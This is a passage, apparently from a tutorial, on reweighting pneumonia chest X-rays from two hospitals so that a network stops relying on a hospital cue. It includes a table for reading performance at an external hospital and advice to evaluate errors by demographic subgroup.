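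A pneumonia image from hospital A gets a weight of 0.22 × 0.40/0.16 = 0.55, and one from hospital B gets 0.22 × 0.60/0.06 = 2.2. Healthy images get weights of 1.3 at hospital A and 0.87 at hospital B. These weights make the pneumonia rate 22% at both hospitals, but the network relies heavily on 600 patients from hospital B, or 480 after the team has set aside its test images.

| Original network: A and B / C | Weighted network: A and B / C | Likely explanation |
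|---|---|---|
| 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.80 | The original network used the hospital, which helped at A and B and hurt at C |
| 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.77 | The drop has another cause, such as different labels, patients or equipment |
| 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.84 | The network relies little on the hospital, though C may share some other cue with A and B |

In the first case, the team should choose the weighted network even though it scores lower at hospitals A and B. In all three cases, the team still has to set a decision threshold and count missed pneumonia and false alarms at hospital C, separately by race, sex, age and projection.
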